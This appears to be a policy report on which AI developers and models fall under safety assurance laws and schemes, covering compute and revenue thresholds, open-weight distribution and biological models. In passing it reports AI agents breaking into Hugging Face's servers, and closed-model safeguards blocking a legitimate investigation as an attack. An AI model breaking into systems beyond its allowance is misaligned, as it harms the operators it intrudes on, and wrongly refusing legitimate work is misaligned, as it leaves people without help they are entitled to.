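# Safety assurance coverage for unlicensed, open-weight and small-developer AI systems

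## What safety assurance is and how a model reaches its users

Safety assurance for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is evidence, checked by someone able to judge it, that the developer has assessed the system's risks and kept them within a stated limit. This evidence comes from assurance programmes, which are laws, government schemes and voluntary agreements under which developers report on their systems, or outsiders test, audit or license them. Every programme has an eligibility rule that determines which developers and models it covers. Common rules cover companies with large revenues, models trained with a great deal of computing power, or firms that agreed to take part. Many models meet none of these conditions. Small companies, university groups and individuals make them, often by modifying a model that a larger company has published for anyone to download.

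If only some AI systems undergo a safety check, what anyone knows about the rest depends partly on what the check consists of, since a company's own report and a government inspection are very different kinds of evidence. It also depends on who holds the model after release, because that determines who can still check it or act on a bad result.

### Forms of assurance

Safety assurance usually takes one of four forms, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. A "safeguard" here is a measure, either in the model or in the software around it, that stops the model from giving dangerous help.

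| Form | Who judges | On what evidence | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's published report | The developer | Its own tests | The developer decides: it may delay release, add safeguards or go ahead |
| Outside test | A government institute, a non-profit or a hired firm | The model's responses to test questions and attempted attacks | The developer may fix the fault, but often has no duty to |
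| Independent audit | An auditor independent of the developer | Tests, plus internal records, staff interviews and unreleased versions of the model | An adverse finding, on which customers, insurers or regulators may act |
| Licence before release | A public authority | Whatever the law requires the applicant to submit | The developer may not release the model |

Developers usually publish their own findings in a "system card" or "model card". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI testing as of December 2025 and found that these cards often leave out how the tests worked and sometimes do not name the outside testers they mention. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have an interest in stronger checks. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky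 to release loses ground to competitors if it waits. Where no law requires a report, a developer may publish nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which released its most advanced models of the time for download without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

In an outside test, someone other than the developer evaluates the model. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the two bodies found. But most outside testers in 2025 could only send prompts to the finished product and read the replies, as any customer can. Few saw the model's written reasoning or the company's internal documents. The tests also covered systems at a single point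 in time, although companies change their systems often, and testers got special access only when companies chose to give it.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. In Brundage and colleagues' vocabulary, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. An audit may involve both, and it relies on information that the public cannot see. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

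- **Level 1** typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system, sees a limited amount of internal information and otherwise relies on the company's statements.
- **Level 2** takes months at least. The auditor also reads decision records, interviews staff across departments and repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they happened as described.
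- **Level 3** would run for years, with full access to the inner workings of every model.
- **Level 4** would aim to catch a company that was actively trying to deceive its auditor.

The last two levels are not yet feasible. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits at level 1. METR is a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Governments have begun to ask for more. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan to make companies with the most advanced models allow independent evaluation.

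The four levels are meant for closed models, which their makers keep on their own or their partners' computers. Only part of the scheme applies to models that anyone can download, where access is less of an obstacle and the safeguards differ. Outsiders can still scrutinize downloadable models, and the same paper mentions a third-party review of OpenAI's safety work on one of them, gpt-oss.

Unlike the other forms of assurance, a licence is required before a product can go on the market. Medicines and aircraft are the precedents. The United States made approval before sale compulsory for medicines only after a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the comparison with medicines imperfect because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula. An AI model has billions of adjustable numbers,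 and its behaviour changes with the software around it. A licence also doesn't guarantee good evidence. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. A licence granted on the developer's word could well offer less assurance than a thorough audit with no legal force.

### Two meanings of "licence"

The word "licence" has two unrelated meanings in this field, which causes confusion. It can mean an authority's permission to release, export or operate a system, or the copyright terms a developer attaches to a model it shares, such as the MIT or Apache licence, both borrowed from open-source software. Özcan and colleagues note that standard copyright licences deal mainly with copying and redistribution and do not restrict how people use the software. Some developers write their own terms that prohibit certain uses,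 but these are hard to enforce. For example, Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Most places do not require approval to release a model, so a university group can legally publish one under the Apache licence without a permit. The model is "unlicensed" only in the sense that no authority has approved it. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A Just Security analysis argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

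Some observers think practice has already departed from the text. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the review a de facto licensing regime and cites the government's intervention that same month against a Claude model already on sale. That intervention used export controls against particular models after release, which falls well short of a general duty to get permission first. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because the government had still not published its review framework by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

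China is the clearest case of a country moving towards requiring legal permission. Its AI companies already work under content controls and a licensing regime, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and in October 2026 two ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of the country's most capable models. The licences were still a draft on 17 November, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), although a duty to register such exports had applied since 16 October. The commerce ministry would exempt technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Controlling it would achieve little, because a permit can only hold back technology that the developer has not yet released.

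### The route of an open-weight model

When a developer releases a model for download, it releases a file of weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download, run and change its weights. Özcan and colleagues prefer this term to "open source" because developers usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

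Suppose a mid-sized company has just trained such a model and has the only copy. It can test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or decide not to release it, and there is no misuse by outsiders to look for yet. Many eligibility rules apply at this point. A common yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. For a conventional language model, this is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes training compute as often a good proxy for performance, and cites estimates that put the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

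The company then uploads the weights to a model hub, a site where developers publish models and others download them. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. The hub and everyone who downloads the model then have their own copies. The hub can count downloads but cannot see what people do with the file. Either the hub or the developer can take the page down, which stops new downloads from that page. Copies already on other people's machines remain, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else.

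One of the people downloading the model works for a ten-person firm that wants a customer-service assistant. The firm trains the model further on its own records, a step known as fine-tuning. This produces a derived model, a new set of weights that the original developer has never seen or tested. If the firm runs the assistant itself, it can see what its customers type and can withdraw the product, while the original developer can do neither.

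The firm also takes on safety work that it may not have expected. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in safeguards, and standard tests often miss this. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University, adds that most closed models come with some safety mechanisms in the service, such as filters on what users send and what the model returns. A builder who starts from open weights has to find and fit such filters. The tools for doing so often duplicate one another or do not work together, which raises the cost. The proceedings also observe that these builders are often the last link between safety advice and a working product.

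Our firm has no data centre, so it passes its derived model to a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Large cloud companies also do this for well-known open-weight developers. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services. The host now holds the weights as well. Requests pass through its machines, so it can notice misuse, though how closely it looks will depend on its contracts and privacy promises. It can cut off a customer or stop offering the model, but nothing prevents that customer from taking the same file to another host.

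The last stop is a user's own computer, where the user needs no account and no connection to the developer, the hub or a host. None of them can therefore see or refuse a request, and nobody can withdraw the model. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

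People have good reasons to use open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists greater control over deployment, data handling and operating costs. There can also be a security benefit. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a 2026 break-in to its servers by OpenAI's AI agents, because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it.

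### How a closed model differs

A closed model's weights stay with the developer or with hosts it has chosen, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests over the internet. The developer can therefore look for misuse across all its customers and act on what it finds. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

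The developer can also withdraw the whole model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. It built a filter that detects the reported technique, blocks the request and sends it to an older model, and it left the underlying model unchanged. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of test cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the filter in place for every user, while Mythos 5 remained available only to a small number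 of vetted American organisations.

None of these steps would have been available for an open-weight model. Anthropic, which had an interest in making the comparison, said its tests had found the same abilities in other models, including Kimi K2.7. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, publishes weights, so if the claim is right, no order to Moonshot could have removed those abilities from copies people had already downloaded.

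Closed models have weaknesses too. A thief who copies the weights can run them without the service's filters, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies sometimes place customised weights in data centres that customers control. A closed service is also hard to assure because the developer can change the model, its filters or its tools without telling the people who tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A downloaded file changes only if its owner changes it, so a sound test of an open-weight model remains valid for every identical copy. The test reveals much less about versions that other people have since made from the model.

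## Rules based on computing power and revenue

The mid-sized company in the example above trained its model with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. American state laws on frontier AI would not apply to it, because they start at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly seventeen times as much. In the European Union, the company would have to provide some documentation, but its model would be below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which a developer must normally assess and reduce severe risks.

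Rules based on computing power or revenue set a threshold and put heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. Other fields also use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of US banks, which face closer supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets. But in AI, easily measured quantities such as computing power and revenue are only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

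### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 share most of their wording, and all three set thresholds for training compute and revenue. They define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A conventional language model with a trillion weights would pass that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold, so a company with $100 billion in sales whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train has no obligations under these laws.

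The laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

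Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has three basic duties under California's SB 53. It must publish a short "transparency report" when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose the same three duties.

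Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, respond to the results, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. They must review it every year. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

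The remaining differences are mostly in timing and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for "large" | More than $500m | More than $500m | More than $500m |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
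| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | Large developers |

The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois signing date comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. All three laws cut the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

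The Illinois audit is the most demanding item in the table, but the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed a framework that it wrote itself. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial stake in the company, and must describe any material departures. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

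A small frontier developer's report is much shorter and gives only the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns testing, which the laws do not require of small developers. The fines apply only to large developers. In New York they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the version of SB 315 that the Senate passed has the same limits, according to the Illinois General Assembly. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. It was $10 million before late amendments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

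The basic duties also suit open-weight models poorly. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying". But a developer can only report incidents it learns about, which is a severe limit once people run their own copies. One of the four kinds of reportable incident is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This hardly applies to a model whose developer lets anyone download and modify it.

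It's also unclear how a state would know that a small frontier developer exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that California has no registration system for identifying the developers its law covers, while New York does. But New York's system lists only large developers, as does the one in Illinois. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP therefore decides for itself whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this arrangement, citing widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York AI rule that let companies determine their own status.

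### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models by training compute and has no revenue threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a fairly modest model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

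Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, though the Act exempts some open-source providers from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, unusually for its size, does not pose systemic risk.

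These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The 10²⁵ presumption is in the Act, while the 10²³ figure comes from guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

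The same guidelines cover people who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only in the exceptional case that the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

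The one-third figure is an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as the underlying question, which the Commission judges case by case. That broader test could matter when someone removes a model's safeguards. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of its original compute, which arguably changes its systemic risk a great deal. The compute used would fall below the one-third figure, so a regulator would have to notice the change some other way.

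Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the rule applies only to outsiders. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result remains part of the same model's life cycle. An outsider who crosses the threshold is generally responsible only for the modification. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that an outsider who crosses it by modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Developers often keep their compute figures private, so a modifier may not know what a third of the original compute would be. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

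### Six cases

The table shows how the four laws apply to five invented developers and one real model, assuming that all the laws are in force and that each developer offers its model in all four places. "Basic duties" are the transparency report, incident reporting and honest statements.

| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed developer: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2bn revenue | Basic and large-developer duties | The same, plus registration | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit | Systemic-risk duties |
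| Open-weight start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $80m revenue | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Foreign open-weight laboratory: 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Company fine-tuning another's model: 10²² FLOP | None | None | Probably none | None as a model provider |
| University biology model: 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no revenue | None | None | None | Probably none |
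| Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None | Systemic-risk duties |

Because of the revenue threshold, the start-up need not publish any test results in the United States, even though its model took two thirds as much compute as the large developer's and anyone can download it. The start-up may also be well funded, since the threshold does not count investment. A company could raise $1 billion, spend most of it on training and still count as small until the year after its sales passed $500 million. The threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the rules by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

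The foreign laboratory's computing power falls between the American and European thresholds. This is realistic, since the ChinaTalk estimates mentioned earlier put the largest Chinese models in the same range. New York's law covers any frontier model used in the state, wherever its developer is based, so the laboratory is exempt because it used too little computing power.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in July 2024, fell into the same gap. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. Meta's revenue was hundreds of times the American threshold, but revenue makes no difference below 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU's transitional rule, Meta would have until August 2027 to bring a model of that age into compliance.

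The fine-tuning company cannot reach the EU's one-third threshold with 10²² FLOP. The smallest model that meets the Commission's compute criterion took 10²³ FLOP to train, and a third of that is more than three times what the company used. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold for an entire model. Hardly anyone who adapts a large open-weight model for their own purposes will come near that amount.

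Fine-tuning a large model probably doesn't, by itself, make someone a frontier developer under Illinois law. All three state laws count both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Read literally, that could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold has created a new frontier model and is a frontier developer. California and New York avoid this by requiring that the developer itself used, or intended to use, that much compute. Illinois's wording is less explicit, but its legislature is unlikely to have wanted to regulate every customer who fine-tunes a large model.

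### How a fixed threshold drifts

A given level of capability takes less compute each year because researchers develop better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. If the amount falls by a factor *r* every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. If *r* is 3, it will take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. A developer could then match today's frontier while staying below both the American threshold and the EU's systemic-risk line.

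How fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 tests of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that it was falling about fourfold a year. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

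| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Compute after three years for what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 1.8× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every 8 months (their central estimate) | 2.8× | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 5 months (fast end of their range) | 5.3× | 6.8 × 10²³ |

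The slowest and fastest rates give answers that differ by a factor of about 25, but at every rate in the table the compute needed falls well below the American threshold of 10²⁶ within three years. Falling from there to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ takes between about 17 months and just under four years.

These figures should be read with care because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their data also end in 2023, so they miss later changes in training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain came from one design change, the move to the transformer, and that this gain grows with the size of the model. In their view, efficiency has improved far more slowly for small models than people had assumed. If they are right, a smooth threefold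 fall overstates how quickly a small developer can catch up.

Whether drift is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. According to its findings, SB 53 is aimed at "the very most advanced" systems and avoids burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On that view, a model that matches the frontier of three years ago may be acceptable, since larger developers will already have discovered what such models can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers who spend most on compute usually find a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else time to prepare before it spreads.

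The argument is weaker when preparation is slow or nobody is doing it. Substantial help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a cheaper model three years later, and more people will be able to get it. To keep covering models at a fixed level of capability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by about two thirds every year. Within a few years, the rules would apply to many of the small developers that California's legislature set out to protect. The legislature recognised this problem, at least in principle, because another of the law's findings is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

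### Other routes to capability below the line

Efficiency gains arrive gradually, but a developer can also reach high capability in one step by building on someone else's work. In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions, then trains a smaller "student" model on those answers. The student learns from worked solutions it might never have produced on its own.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using its R1 reasoning model to help produce about 800,000 training samples, then fine-tuning several smaller open-weight models on them, a process called distillation. One of these, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, then solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. When DeepSeek trained the same base model directly through trial and error, without a teacher model,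 it solved only 47%.

Even if the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the one-third rule would require for that base model. The state laws do not clearly count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distilling the 32-billion-weight model would have cost far less than that. The amended act, which follows California's definition, dropped the provision.

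R1 itself also fell below the thresholds. It was built on DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and R1's further training added little by comparison. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build hugely influential and potentially risky models.

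Developers can also use more compute when a model answers instead of during training. A reasoning model that works through a problem at length will often do better than one that answers immediately, and a user can run many attempts and pick the best. The training total doesn't include this extra compute. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift towards such methods as a reason to worry about training thresholds, along with the difficulty of accounting for distillation and machine-generated training data.

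A developer may not need a generally capable model. A model that only has to do one dangerous task well can be much smaller than one that writes essays, translates and explains tax law. The clearest examples are in biology.

### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences the way language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict protein shapes, find the effects of mutations and design molecules for medicines. Some of these abilities could also help a skilled person make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

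The university model in the table resembles Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners released openly in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a very large training run for biology, though small compared with those of frontier language models. As a precaution, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, which no law in the table would have required them to do.

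The EU result is "probably none" because such a model produces genetic sequences rather than language, images or video, even though its 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the Commission's 10²³ figure. The American laws similarly cover only models "designed for generality of output", so a biology model might not be covered even if it passed 10²⁶. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

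President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The university model would have exceeded the lower threshold about twentyfold. None of the four laws has a similar provision for biological models.

Two surveys give an idea of what the current rules leave out. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed how useful 57 leading tools could be to someone seeking to cause harm. It placed 13 in the highest-risk group, and eight of these were fully open. *Biology AI models are scaling rapidly* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found safeguards in only 3% of the 375 biological models it examined.

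The 3% figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because many biological models have little potential for misuse and so little need for safeguards. The eight open tools in the highest-risk group are more worrying, because they have a capability that experts consider dangerous and nobody can recall their weights. Even so, the danger depends on the user, who still needs training to interpret the output and a laboratory to make anything, whereas a chatbot can also help people who lack the training.

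Lowering the compute threshold for biology would only partly solve this. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover the largest models, including some whose developers have already taken care with them, but miss small models built for a sensitive task. The RAND Europe index was based on what each tool can do. Assessing this is slower and requires experts, but it is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

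### Which trigger to use

Training compute became the usual trigger for good practical reasons. Bommasani and colleagues note that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that the operators of large data centres could help to verify it. A developer that knows in advance that the rules will apply can plan its testing and keep the right records from the start. But compute does not reflect how a developer releases a model or how many people use it, and different types of model need very different amounts. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to their draft report. The respondents who commented on compute disagreed about whether to keep using it, though they all accepted that it has significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on compute alone, and that it may work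 best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

Training cost is closely related to compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost threshold of $100 million, and New York's RAISE Act originally combined the same cost threshold with one of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A cost threshold also becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve, and outsiders have trouble checking what a company paid.

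Revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold protects firms that could not afford a compliance department. Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding how much work a developer can reasonably take on. The state laws also use it to decide whether anyone has to look for catastrophic risks at all, which makes little sense because a developer's revenue indicates almost nothing about its model. A start-up with $80 million in sales may be unable to produce everything that Google can, but that is a reason to ask for a simpler assessment or have someone else carry it out, rather than to go without one.

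Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the developer as a whole, with a trigger such as very large annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks arise from what a company does across all its work, including how it secures its weights and uses unreleased models internally. A rule based on a single finished model can miss these risks, and companies can rearrange their training runs to stay below a per-model threshold. Spending on AI is also a better measure than total revenue or staff numbers, which could cover a bank or carmaker that is only experimenting with AI.

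However, the developer-wide approach has a serious gap for open-weight models. It works well when a few rich companies make all the dangerous systems and keep control of them, but it would miss a small laboratory with an efficient model and anyone who modifies a model after release. Bommasani and colleagues consider ordinary company-level thresholds generally undesirable for much the same reason.

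The most direct approach is to regulate models according to what they can do. A capability trigger would treat two models alike if they gave equally good help with a cyberattack, even if one took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the other 10²⁴. It would not become outdated as training became more efficient, and it could cover a specialised biology model. Outsiders could also repeat the tests, more easily on an open-weight model than on a closed one.

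But a capability trigger is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. The results come only after the developer has paid for training, and experts still disagree about which tests are trustworthy. A model can also score poorly because the testers didn't try hard enough or lacked the right tools. If every small developer had to prove that its model was below the threshold, the rule would burden the people that thresholds are meant to spare.

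Regulators could instead look at how widely people use a model. Computing power doesn't measure this, and a mediocre model in millions of products can do more damage than a better one that nobody uses. Usage figures arrive late, though, and developers of open-weight models may not have them.

The EU combines several of these approaches. Its 10²⁵ threshold is a default, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after considering its test results, size, training data and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models below the threshold that may need designation. In principle, this could deal with distillation and drift without a change in the law. But it works only if someone examines these smaller models closely enough to raise an alert, and a panel cannot do that for every new upload to a model hub.

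The American state laws are harder to adjust. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but the legislature would have to make any change. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, because reliable tests are rarely simple and a developer cannot know a model's test results before training it.

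## Programmes limited to closed models, invited firms or signatories

The state laws are mandatory for any developer above their thresholds. The US federal government has no such thresholds, and its programmes cover companies that keep their weights private, accepted an invitation or signed an agreement. The open-weight start-up in the earlier table, with its 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, would have to send California a short report but would probably be outside all the federal programmes.

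The EU also makes an exception for open models, but it is much narrower and excludes models powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. It has five steps:

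1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
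4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The trigger is based on capability, but the benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a biology model could give excellent help with a pathogen and never become a covered frontier model. Developers can't run the secret tests, so they have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

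The order doesn't specify what happens if a model does badly. The government can examine the model, but the developer may still release it and has no duty to fix what the testers find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to identify the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money and doesn't make clear who will do the technical work.

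Nothing in the order distinguishes open models from closed ones. That distinction came later, in the framework that officials wrote to carry it out.

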